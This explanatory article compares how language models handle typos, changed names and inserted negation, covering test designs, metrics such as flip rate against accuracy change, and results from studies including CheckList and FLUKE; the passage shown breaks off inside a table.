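# Why language models cope better with some changes to a text than with others: typos, changed names and negation compared

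## What do typos, entity changes and negation ask of a language model?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely in a given place. People use these models to sort reviews, answer questions about documents and solve problems written in plain English, and the text they supply is usually messy. To test a model, researchers make a deliberate, usually small change to a text, called a *perturbation*, and compare the model's output before and after. *Robustness* is how well the model still gives the right answer after the perturbation. Some perturbations change the right answer, so a robust model has to change its answer in those cases and keep it in the others.

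The table shows how a model should answer the question "Was the hotel clean?" after each of three changes to the sentence "The hotel in Lisbon was clean": a misspelling, a different city and an inserted "not". The last column does the same for a different question.

| Sentence | "Was the hotel clean?" | "Which city was the hotel in?" |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel in Lisbon was clean. | Yes | Lisbon |
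| The hotel in Lisbon was claen. | Yes | Lisbon |
| The hotel in Oslo was clean. | Yes | Oslo |
| The hotel in Lisbon was not clean. | No | Lisbon |

The typo changes neither answer. The "not" reverses the answer about cleanliness but doesn't affect the one about the city. The new name changes only one of the two answers. A model that simply repeated its old answers would be right in four of the six edited cases, so a model that looks stable may just be ignoring the edits.

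A typo is normally a *meaning-preserving change*, which leaves the correct answer the same. But a typo can change the meaning if it produces another real word, as when "the pool is now open" becomes "the pool is not open". Careful experimenters screen out such typos. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a set of 12,600 French inputs and rejected any keyboard slip that formed another common French word. They also kept the apostrophe in "d'eux" (of them), because removing it produces "deux" (two).

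Inserting a negation is normally a *meaning-changing edit*, one that changes the correct answer, but exceptions are more frequent here. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) turned "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" into a question about what planet is *not* known by that name. The negation changes the answer to the question, but their task was to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, which stays the same. A program cannot reliably tell these cases apart, so three annotators checked the negated samples by hand, spending about a minute on each sample, and corrected the expected answer where the edit had changed it.

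The pair also asked 20 people to judge edited samples. The judges found that 94% of the samples with character-level errors, repeated words or wrong verb forms were understandable and kept their meaning. In a mixed group of samples with negations, deleted words, synonyms or reordered words, only 39% still made sense and kept their original label. Another 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. An experimenter who skips this check will count flaws in the test samples as model errors.

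Changing an *entity* (a named person, place, organisation or thing) may or may not change the correct answer, and neither is the norm. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces the characters' names in school mathematics problems, which doesn't change the answers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages with fictitious ones. They therefore had to sort their questions into "variant" questions, whose answers change with the entities, and "invariant" questions, whose answers stay the same. Both kinds use the same rewritten passage.

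### Invariance tests and directional tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave these two demands the names the field still uses. Their method, CheckList, borrows from software testing. An *invariance test* makes a meaning-preserving change and requires the output to stay the same. For example, swapping two letters in a customer's tweet to an airline, or replacing "Cuba" with "Canada", should not change the model's judgement of the customer's mood. A *directional test* makes an edit with a known effect and requires the output to change accordingly. If someone adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the estimated mood must not become more positive.

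In some directional tests, the model should change its answer to a particular new one. One CheckList task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, as "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" do. If England is changed to Turkey in only the second question, the model should now label the questions as different. In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced a person's name in both questions with the same new name, which should leave the model's answer unchanged. Within a single task, then, whether the answer should change after a substitution can depend on whether the experimenter makes it in one question or both.

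Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. This makes the tests easy to create, but it also means they can miss wrong answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer before and after a typo passes the invariance test, and a program that called every tweet positive would pass every invariance test. That program would fail any directional test that requires a different answer, so a high score on invariance tests alone means little.

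CheckList mostly tested negation in another way, using short sentences written from templates ("I didn't love the food") whose correct labels were known in advance. The failure rate on such sentences is an ordinary error rate, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of predictions that a typo changes.

### Measuring what an edit does

Robustness is usually measured as a difference in accuracy. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as accuracy on the perturbed test data minus accuracy on the original. The result is usually negative, and a lower number means a less robust model.

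This is a net figure, and it can hide a good deal. An edit may break an answer that was right, and it may also repair one that was wrong. If an edit breaks *b* answers and repairs *r* of them in a test of *n* questions, then

- change in accuracy = (*r* − *b*) / *n*
- share of questions whose correctness changed = (*r* + *b*) / *n*

The second line is a paired score, because it compares each question with its edited version and counts every change in correctness. A third measure, often called the flip rate, is the share of predictions that change, including from one wrong answer to another.

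The following numbers are invented. Each model answers 100 questions. Model C's are all yes-or-no questions, each with an inserted "not" that reverses the correct answer.

| | Right before | Right after | Broken | Repaired | Change in accuracy | Predictions changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, typos | 80 | 74 | 6 | 0 | −6 points | 6% | 6% |
| Model B, typos | 80 | 80 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 28% | 24% |
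| Model C, "not" inserted | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | −60 points | 0% | 100% |

Model B is more robust to typos than Model A in accuracy, but typos changed 28 of its answers, four of them from one wrong option to another, and only six of Model A's. A user who typed the same question twice, once with a typo, would be far more likely to get two different answers from Model B. Model C ignored every "not", so its flip rate under negation was zero. That is the worst possible result for negation but would be perfect for typos, so interpreting a flip rate requires knowing whether the answers should have changed.

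Real models can behave somewhat like Model B. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, swapped easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", in the questions of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test of 1,172 items. Net accuracy hardly changed on any model, but about fifty answers changed on each. When "off" replaced "of" in "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", one model switched from the correct answer, wind, to snow.

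Models with similar flip rates can also lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), the same perturbation changed about 19.5% of the labels from both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8, because more of Qwen's changes were from one wrong label to another.

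Studies differ in which of these quantities they report and in what they mean by "flip". *Fragile Reasoning* counts a flip only when a right answer turns wrong, which is *b* alone. For each question, Tighidet and colleagues subtract the model's score on the original from its average score over ten fictitious versions. A model that was right on the original and on seven of the ten versions would get −0.3 for that question. Averaging over ten sets of names limits the effect of any one odd name, but the mean over all questions is again a net figure.

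A count of changed answers can also mislead because many models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different answers with no edit at all. A fair comparison turns off this randomness or measures its effect. The count can also miss changes in a model's probabilities that don't yet change its answer. Yu and colleagues removed some of the French accents from a mathematics question, and Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. It got the answer wrong after they removed one more, but the probability it assigned to the right answer had already shifted at the earlier step.

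### Tokens, attention and layers

Misspellings can cause problems for a language model because of how text is prepared for it. Before the model processes a text, a fixed routine cuts it into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelled one usually has no token of its own, so the routine splits it into smaller pieces that seldom occur together, which is called *fragmentation*.

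Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, illustrate the effect with the question "Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface?" One version replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, so "explains" becomes "expkains". Another swaps two letters, so "melted" becomes "meltde". A control version only adds "Um" at the start. Each misspelling replaces a familiar token with fragments, while the control lengthens the prompt but leaves the familiar tokens whole, so comparing them separates the effect of broken words from the effect of extra length.

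Inserting "not" doesn't break up any words, and "not" itself is so common in English that the tokenizer keeps it whole. Well-known names usually cause little trouble either, but an invented surname may be split into pieces much as a typo is, which complicates experiments that use fictitious people.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of *layers* revises in turn. Within a layer, the model uses *attention* to draw information from other tokens at each position. Many units called *heads* do this in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens to draw from. In "The hotel in Lisbon was not clean", attention has to combine "not" with "clean", and the combined result has to reach the place where the model produces its answer. The large version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so such a transfer could succeed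 or fail in any of 384 heads, and current models have far more.

Most of the early evidence concerns BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, which researchers used differently from today's models. They took a model already trained on general text and *fine-tuned* it, that is, trained it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. The resulting classifier can only choose among that task's labels, and it may have learned surface cues that happen to go with those labels in that dataset. A large model such as GPT-5.4 or Qwen3 instead receives the task as a written instruction, a *prompt*, and usually writes its answer out, sometimes after several steps of reasoning. A weakness of a fine-tuned classifier may come from its small training set, which can't explain the behaviour of a model that never saw that set. Results from the two kinds of system therefore need to be interpreted separately,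 even when the edit is identical.

### Where the question comes from

The early tests dealt mostly with ordinary noise, meaning errors and variations that arise without anyone intending harm. Researchers have studied adversarial attacks separately. In these, someone searches for the particular edit that makes a model fail, often with access to the model's internal numbers. Moradi and Samwald call such attacks worst-case scenarios that seldom occur in real use. An attack shows that a damaging edit exists, but only tests with ordinary noise can measure how often a hurried typist will make one.

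Between 2019 and 2021, several groups ran tests of this kind. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, put different people's names into the same sentences and recorded the scores from a sentiment model and a toxicity model. The gap between the highest and lowest score for a sentence averaged 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, depending on the text collection, and a little over 0.10 for toxicity. CheckList then tested typos, names and negation together and found failures on all three. Moradi and Samwald compared four models on fourteen kinds of edit and noted that some models handle particular kinds better than other models do.

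They guessed at a few reasons, for instance that ELMo, an older model, might resist typos because it builds its words from characters. Zhang and colleagues studied the reasons directly. They observed that earlier work had covered "typos, changed entities, negation, etc." and shown uneven results, without any deeper analysis of the cause. They proposed that a model's performance drops most under the perturbations it most readily learns to detect.

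Zhang and colleagues tested eight perturbations, including keyboard typos, shuffled words and letters replaced by look-alike digits, but no entity changes or negation. The omission follows from their method, which required every perturbation to keep the correct label unchanged, excluding most negations, and to leave a trace that a model could learn to spot. They ruled out swapping gendered words because the swapped text looks like any other text, and the same is true of a sentence with Oslo in place of Lisbon.

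## Which kind of change does the most harm?

Other groups did test negation alongside typos, and some also tested changed names, but their results conflict. The conflict is easiest to see among three groups that used nearly the same model and task. All three tested BERT on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Two of them are Ribeiro and colleagues, with CheckList, and Moradi and Samwald. The third is Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), whose paper *FLUKE* applied 17 kinds of small edit to six tasks.

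| BERT on sentiment | Typo | Changed name | Negation | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.6% (people), 7.6% (places) | 13% to 98% | Typos and names: predictions that changed. Negation: wrong answers on template sentences |
| Moradi and Samwald | 16.7 points (one wrong key), 30.2 points (common misspelling) | not tested | 7.6 points | Accuracy lost |
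| Otmakhova and colleagues | 4.0% | 5.0% | 22.9% | Answers whose correctness changed |

Negation harms BERT the most in the top and bottom rows but the least in the middle row, where one mistyped character does more than twice as much harm. Much of this disagreement comes from what each group counted and how it chose its test texts, but part of it has no obvious explanation.

### What each figure counts

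In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services, BERT and RoBERTa. They got similar results when they retested the services in April 2020. The table gives failure rates in per cent. A failure is a changed prediction in the first three rows and a wrong answer in the others.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
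| Place changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Person's name changed | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Plain opinion ("That cabin crew is extraordinary") | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Plain neutral sentence ("That is a private aircraft") | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral sentence ("This aircraft is not private") | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
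| Criticism withdrawn at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise, with other words in between | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The plain sentences give a rough baseline for the negated ones. Google's service was wrong on 15% of plain opinions and 54% of negated criticisms, so negation accounts for roughly 39 points of the second figure. For BERT, the neutral sentences can't be used to test negation, because it failed on 95% of them even without a "not". Its training reviews were labelled only positive or negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral only when the model's probability for "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. The commercial services handled plain neutral text well, so their failures on the negated version reflect the "not". Amazon's failure rate, for example, rose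 from 5% on the plain neutral sentences to 74% on the negated ones.

The last two rows have no plain counterpart. A failure rate of 100% there shows that a service cannot handle that pattern, but not how often customers write such sentences. The rate also depends heavily on the template. Microsoft's service failed on 19% of one kind of sentence and on every sentence of another, so averaging these rates would not give an overall failure rate for negation to compare with the 5.6% for typos.

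Moradi and Samwald used the same unit for all their edits, and for the figures above they made at most one edit in each text. But they chose the texts differently. They put typos into the whole test set of 2,210 film reviews, but tested negation on only 200. Annotators had selected those 200 from 291 negated reviews, dropping any that no longer made sense or no longer had a clear label. Moradi and Samwald then compared BERT's score on the 200 with its score on the full unedited test set. The reviews that passed were probably also the easier ones, which would make negation look less harmful than it is. A sample of 200 also has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the true loss could be roughly 3 to 13 points.

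Otmakhova and colleagues avoided this problem by using the paired score, which compares results on the same texts before and after the edit. They had GPT-4o write the edits, discarded any that changed too many letters, and paid crowdworkers to check that the remaining texts were fluent and contained the intended edit. Annotators then labelled the edited texts without seeing the original labels, and the team dropped any text the annotators found unclear. About 100 texts remained for each type of edit in each task.

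Their negations take five forms, from a plain "not" to "seldom", "fearless" and "not unafraid", and many don't change the right answer. In the film reviews, 53% of the negations called for a new label. Since there are only two labels, a model that ignored every negation would change from right to wrong, or wrong to right, on exactly those 53%. BERT did so on only 22.9% of the reviews, so it must have reversed its answer on more than half of those where it needed to. That is a poor result, but much better than the near-total failure that results on some CheckList templates suggest.

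The typo figures are harder to reconcile. A model's accuracy can't fall by more than the share of its predictions that change. So swapping a pair of letters lowered BERT's accuracy by at most about 5 points in CheckList, and a misspelling lowered it by at most 4 in *FLUKE* (with 100 texts, the 95% interval for the share of changed predictions runs from 1.6% to 9.8%). Moradi and Samwald found a loss of 14 to 17 points for every kind of single-letter error, though they used the large version of BERT, which should if anything be more robust. They also describe their reviews as sorted into five grades of sentiment, while the other two groups trained BERT on reviews with two. Predictions are easier to change when the grades are finer, but BERT scored 92.2% on their unedited reviews, so the finer grades can't have given it much trouble.

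Moradi and Samwald's result for common misspellings is even odder. "Florescent" for "fluorescent" looks no stranger than "firsdt" for "first", yet misspellings of that kind lowered BERT's score about twice as much as random typos did. These errors can only be added to texts that contain a word from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, so those texts may differ from the rest, and they do not report BERT's score on the unedited versions of those texts alone. The smaller losses from typos deserve more trust until someone repeats the test, because two groups found them independently.

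### How much depends on the task

Those doubts apply more to the size of the losses than to the pattern across tasks. The next table shows how a single edit changed BERT's score on each of the five tasks Moradi and Samwald tried.

| Task | Unedited | One wrong key | Common misspelling | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 90.4 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 89.1 |
| Sentiment | 92.2 | 75.5 | 62.0 | 84.6 |
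| Finding named entities | 92.6 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| Answering questions | 91.6 | 81.1 | 68.6 | 84.9 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 82.5 | 73.0 | 68.6 | 68.5 |

On question sorting, common misspellings lowered BERT's score by 32 points, while negation lowered it by 1.3, which is well within the margin of error. As in the red planet example, a "not" seldom affects the type of answer, so a model can usually ignore it and still sort the question correctly. On sentence similarity, misspellings and negation did equal harm. That task is scored by how closely the model's ratings correlate with people's, and adding "not" to one of two otherwise matching sentences should change the rating a good deal. RoBERTa showed the same contrast. On question sorting, its score fell from 93.1 to 60.5 with misspellings and to 90.3 with negation. On similarity, it fell from 83.9 to 69.5 with misspellings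 and to 69.2 with negation.

Otmakhova and colleagues found an equally strong dependence on the task, in newer models too. Their six tasks were:

- sentiment in film reviews
- coreference, or deciding whom a pronoun refers to
- spotting whether a speaker's last remark contradicts the earlier conversation
- finding names in Wikipedia sentences and labelling them as people, places and so on
- school mathematics problems
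- following instructions that a program can check, such as using a given word three times

The researchers fine-tuned the small models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, for the first four tasks and gave the large models written instructions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. All figures are rounded to whole numbers. Each is the percentage of texts on which the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, except for finding names, where it is the average change in the score per sentence.

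| Task | Change | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Spelling | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Names | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| | Negation | 23 | 21 | 25 | 17 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Coreference | Spelling | 11 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| | Names | 8 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| | Negation | 26 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 22 | 22 | 31 |
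| Contradiction | Spelling | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| | Names | 7 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 13 |
| | Negation | 29 | 39 | 31 | 31 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Finding names | Spelling | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| | Names | 25 | 28 | 29 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 22 | 28 |
| | Negation | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Mathematics | Spelling | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | Names | – | – | – | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
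| | Negation | – | – | – | 15 | 15 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Instructions | Spelling | – | – | – | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| | Names | – | – | – | 9 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| | Negation | – | – | – | 24 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 23 |

Negation changed more answers than misspelling did in all 42 pairings of a model with a task, a result that noise alone is very unlikely to produce. The individual figures are less certain because each is based on only about 100 texts. A measured score of 5% could reflect a true score anywhere from 2% to 11%, and one of 25% anywhere from 17% to 34%. GPT-5's 7% on negated mathematics problems is therefore not reliably better than GPT-4o's 15%.

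The margin is narrow for finding names, where a "not" matters little because Lisbon is a place whether or not anyone went there. It is wide for coreference, where a "not" can change who a pronoun refers to. In "Tom beat Sam because he was prepared", "he" is Tom, but inserting "not" before "prepared" makes "he" Sam. Negations changed the right answer in 49% of the coreference texts and 41% of the conversations. By the measure used above for BERT, GPT-2's 39% on contradiction is close to the 41% of a model that ignored negation.

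Negating a statement in a mathematics problem can change the correct answer. In one example, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and the goal is to find how many students are not. The answer is 17. If a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on a team, the answer is 7. In the instruction task, a typical negation changes a requirement for fewer than ten words in capitals into a requirement for more than ten.

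The rows for names need more caution. The edit swaps in names from regions that probably seldom appear in training data, so "Anna" becomes "Dongxin", but it also replaces ordinary nouns with culturally specific ones. In one example, a bat becomes a "lakau" and a ball becomes a "polo". Some of these scores may come from the unfamiliar nouns.

The largest scores for changed names, 22% to 29% on the task of finding names, mostly don't reflect harm. The score counts corrected answers as well as new errors, and Otmakhova and colleagues report that in most cases the models found the new names more easily than the originals. The labels were also unreliable, since a majority of the annotators agreed on the entities in only 59% of these sentences. For negation on the other classification tasks, a majority agreed on 79% to 84% of the texts, so some of the models' apparent errors there may also be texts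 on which people disagree.

The form of a test can reverse a result within a single task, as CheckList's question pairs show. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on these questions, which come from the website Quora. Both models were about 91% accurate on the ordinary test set.

| Test on question pairs | Right response | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | Keep the answer | 18.2% | 12.0% |
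| Same new name in both questions | Keep the answer | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| New name in one question only | "Different" | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| "Not biased" against "biased" | "Different" | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| "Positive" against "not negative" | "Same" | 81.6% | 88.6% |

RoBERTa never failed the simpler negation test but failed the harder one, in the last row, almost every time. A classifier that took any unmatched "not" as a sign that the questions differ would get similar results, since it would always pass the simpler test and always fail the harder one. Negation is therefore either harmless to RoBERTa or far more harmful than any typo, depending on the test.

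The failure rate for changed names was about three times as high when the correct answer changed as when it stayed the same. Both models often still labelled two questions as the same after the name in one was changed from Donald Trump to John Green. Swapped letters also caused BERT to fail more than three times as often when comparing questions as when classifying sentiment. This may be because comparing questions depends on matching their words and a typo removes a match, but Ribeiro and colleagues didn't test that.

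### Larger models and reasoning models

Negation scores hardly improve across the big table, although its oldest models date from 2018 and 2019 and GPT-5 from 2025. On coreference, the fine-tuned models score 23% to 26% and the large ones 21% to 31%. Otmakhova and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by giving the mathematics problems to three versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). From the smallest version to the largest, the score for misspellings fell from 10% to 2% and stayed there. The score for negation went from 22% to 17% to 18%, and the score for names from 8% to 3% to 7%.

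They conclude that scale helps only with surface changes, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The score for replacing a word with a synonym, an idiom or a made-up word, which they class as a change of meaning, fell from 12% to 1% before rising to 5%. Rewriting in a casual style also did much less harm to the two larger models. The test covers only one model family on one task, but it does show that Llama's trouble with negated mathematics problems barely shrank as the model grew fiftyfold.

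Other studies also mostly find that larger models cope better with typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the small models in Google's Gemma family lost 9.9% of their performance at a typo rate of 10%, while the large ones lost 3.7%. Yu and colleagues, working with French, also found that larger models lost less accuracy in both families they compared. However, *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear correlation between size and robustness, with at most a slight advantage for larger models on minor letter errors.

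Otmakhova and colleagues make the surprising claim that reasoning models are less robust on some tasks. Averaged over all 17 edits, DeepSeek R1 scored 13.0% on finding names and GPT-5 9.3%, against 6.4% to 7.5% for the other three large models, where a higher score means more changes between paired answers. But the team switched off random word choice for the ordinary models and left it on, at the default level, for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Some of the reasoning models' answers would therefore have changed with no edit at all, and the score counts those changes too. DeepSeek R1 never scored below 8% on finding names, even for edits as harmless as changing a linking word, while Llama 3.1 went as low as 1%. A constant amount of random variation would produce that pattern, and a second run on the unedited texts would have measured how much there was.

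The reasoning models did better on mathematics, with averages of 1.6% and 2.0%, compared with 2.7% to 5.5% for the other models. Randomness could only have made their mathematics results worse, so this advantage is more believable than their weakness on names.

The team also added a warning to GPT-5's prompt that named the edit, but this did not consistently improve its scores. For negation, the change in score ranged from −5 to +4 points, depending on the task.

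In several newer comparisons, typos did the most harm. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models could work out what a user wants from a voice assistant, with four edits to 500 requests. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, typos lowered scores the most. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 points, but the others lost between 6.9 and 26. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and putting everything in lower case caused no measurable loss. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean requests, lost nearly nine times as much to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used a single random set of typos, so the exact figures could shift. Yu and colleagues likewise found that keyboard typos, at their heaviest setting, lowered the scores of all six of their models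 more than any other surface change did, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing errors lowered scores by several points, while paraphrases had little effect.

These results don't contradict *FLUKE*. The voice-assistant and French tests compare typos only with other surface changes, such as missing punctuation or accents. Typos can do the most harm among these and still do less harm than adding a "not".

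### How many of the failures are real?

The largest comparison comes from software testing. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 *metamorphic relations* from 44 earlier papers. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs for two related inputs should be related, so invariance and directional tests are both examples. The team turned 36 of the rules into automatic tests and ran them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, an open model. The tests used 1,000 texts from each of four tasks: question answering, sentiment, inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and relation extraction (naming the relation between two entities in a text). Of about 560,000 comparisons, 18% failed.

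The failure rates for typos were 18% with swapped letters, 20% with misspelled words and 21% with wrong keys, compared with 27% for added negation. None of the 36 rules changes only names. The closest rule, which replaces a word with another of the same category, had a failure rate of 37%. Negation again had a higher failure rate than typos, but the margin was much smaller than in *FLUKE*, which used far fewer texts.

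However, the results of a large study can still include false alarms. Cho and colleagues read 967 of the reported failures and judged that only 62% were real. Their later paper on the software, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the rule and the task. That range is wide enough to reverse the ranking. If 30% of the failures with wrong keys and 50% of those with negation were false alarms, the true failure rates would be about 15% for wrong keys and 14% for negation.

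Many false alarms came from bad edits. One misspelling in a question about Chile turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few people could read. Negation can also cause false alarms, because the rule requires a different output whenever someone adds a "not". In the hotel example, a model that correctly kept answering "Lisbon" would fail.

Other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers. The software rates the similarity of two answers and counts them as the same above 0.8 and as different below 0.4, so a pair rated 0.6 fails whether the rule requires the same answer or a different one. In question answering, the software sometimes failed to count "unknown" and a longer way of declining to answer as the same.

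Relation extraction had the most failures, 32%. When a relation runs in one direction, as from parent to child, swapping the two entities should produce the opposite relation, and the models failed this test 80% of the time. They failed 6% of the time when the relation was symmetrical and the answer should have stayed the same. As with names in the Quora questions, the models failed far more often when the answer had to change. These failure rates are the least trustworthy, though, because the models' answers on the unedited texts matched the dataset's label only about 13% of the time. The match was low partly because several labels can be right ("son" and "successor" both describe how Charles II relates to Charles I).

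Randomness plays a part here as well. The team ran each failing pair nine more times, and only 28% failed on all ten occasions.

A benchmark can mislead even when the edit is flawless and the label is correct. A text may contain a *shortcut*, a surface cue that leads to the right answer without the reasoning the task calls for. Earlier work found that fine-tuned classifiers keep much of their accuracy on inference tests with every noun deleted or the words shuffled, so they cannot need the whole sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated such experiments with eight large models. They found no link between a model's exposure to the benchmarks in training and its robustness. Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that no model can have seen. They conclude that robustness on familiar inference benchmarks reflects shortcuts and is better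 evidence about the benchmark than about the model.

If the same holds for other benchmarks, it makes typos look less harmful and negation more harmful. A review with four favourable adjectives can lose one to a typo and remain easy to classify, so relying on such adjectives as a shortcut helps the model keep its answer. When a "not" reverses the meaning of the review, the same adjectives point to the wrong answer. Negation could therefore do more harm than typos in *FLUKE* partly because of the texts used. A fair test would use texts in which every word affects the answer, so that a typo is as likely to do damage as a "not".

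## Do the number of edits or the difficulty of the questions explain the differences?

Two simple explanations could account for these uneven results. Some changes may do more harm only because they alter more of the text. Or the questions may already have been hard, so that almost any change would have made the model answer wrongly.

If the amount of altered text explains the differences, harm should grow with the number of edits, and changes of equal size should do roughly equal harm. If difficulty explains them, models should tend to fail on the same questions after a typo as after a rewording, and different models should often fail on the same questions. Difficulty can't explain why two kinds of change do different amounts of harm to the same questions, because the questions are equally hard both times. But difficulty can create a false difference when researchers test each kind of change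 on different texts, as Moradi and Samwald did with their 200 selected reviews.

### More edits of the same kind

Within one kind of change, more edits usually do more harm. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested systems in which a search program finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The table shows the percentage of the relevant documents that one search program, BGE-base, returned among its first five results for edited questions.

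| Question set | Original | Formal rewording | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 71.8 | 69.3 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| Natural Questions | 64.6 | 61.7 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 36.1 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 27.8 |

All four search programs in the study did worse with the higher level of typos, on all three question sets. Other experiments also found more harm from more typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested models on questions they had answered correctly, with between 1 and 16 tokens now misspelled. Larger models kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones as typos increased. In *Code Roulette* (2025), as the rate of typos in a programming request rose, the resulting code became less similar to the code from the clean request.

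The pattern is weaker for some other changes. Meta's *Brittlebench*, which applies meaning-preserving changes to existing benchmarks, found that the performance of Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B declined fairly steadily as typos accumulated in prompts. Adding more spaces or line breaks around the prompt mostly made performance rise and fall slightly.

Deleting most of a prompt can have almost no effect. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from the programming site LeetCode, deleted more of the wording at each of ten steps, and ran the models' programs on the original problems' tests. As long as the prompt kept a descriptive function name, at least 80% of the programs passed at every step, about the same as with the full text. The problems were probably in the models' training data, so the models could recognise them from the name. It is unclear how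 much text was missing by the end. Ismailov and Asanova report a loss of 90%, but they also describe each cut as a tenth of the *remaining* text, which would leave about 35% after ten steps.

Swapping a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", had far more effect on the same problems. On average, 54% of the resulting programs failed the original tests. That average covers up to ten successive swaps. Some of the failures were also ordinary mistakes, since 8% to 15% of the unedited problems failed too. Even so, changing a few words altered the outcome more often than removing most of the prompt.

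### Changes of similar size

*Brittlebench* offers an even cleaner comparison, between two edits that each add ten characters and leave the question unchanged. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 43.5% on six multiple-choice benchmarks without the edits. Five spaces at each end of the prompt lowered its score to 39.9%, while five quotation marks at each end lowered it to 21.9%, a drop six times as large. Typos in about half of the words lowered it only to 34.2%.

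The commercial models were much less sensitive to quotation marks. The next table shows how many points they lost on the same benchmarks. "Worst" is the loss from the most harmful change in each group, the figure the Meta team emphasises. "Average" is the mean loss over all changes in the group.

| Group of changes | Claude Opus 4.5, worst | Claude Opus 4.5, average | GPT-5, worst | GPT-5, average |
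|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise (6 changes) | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
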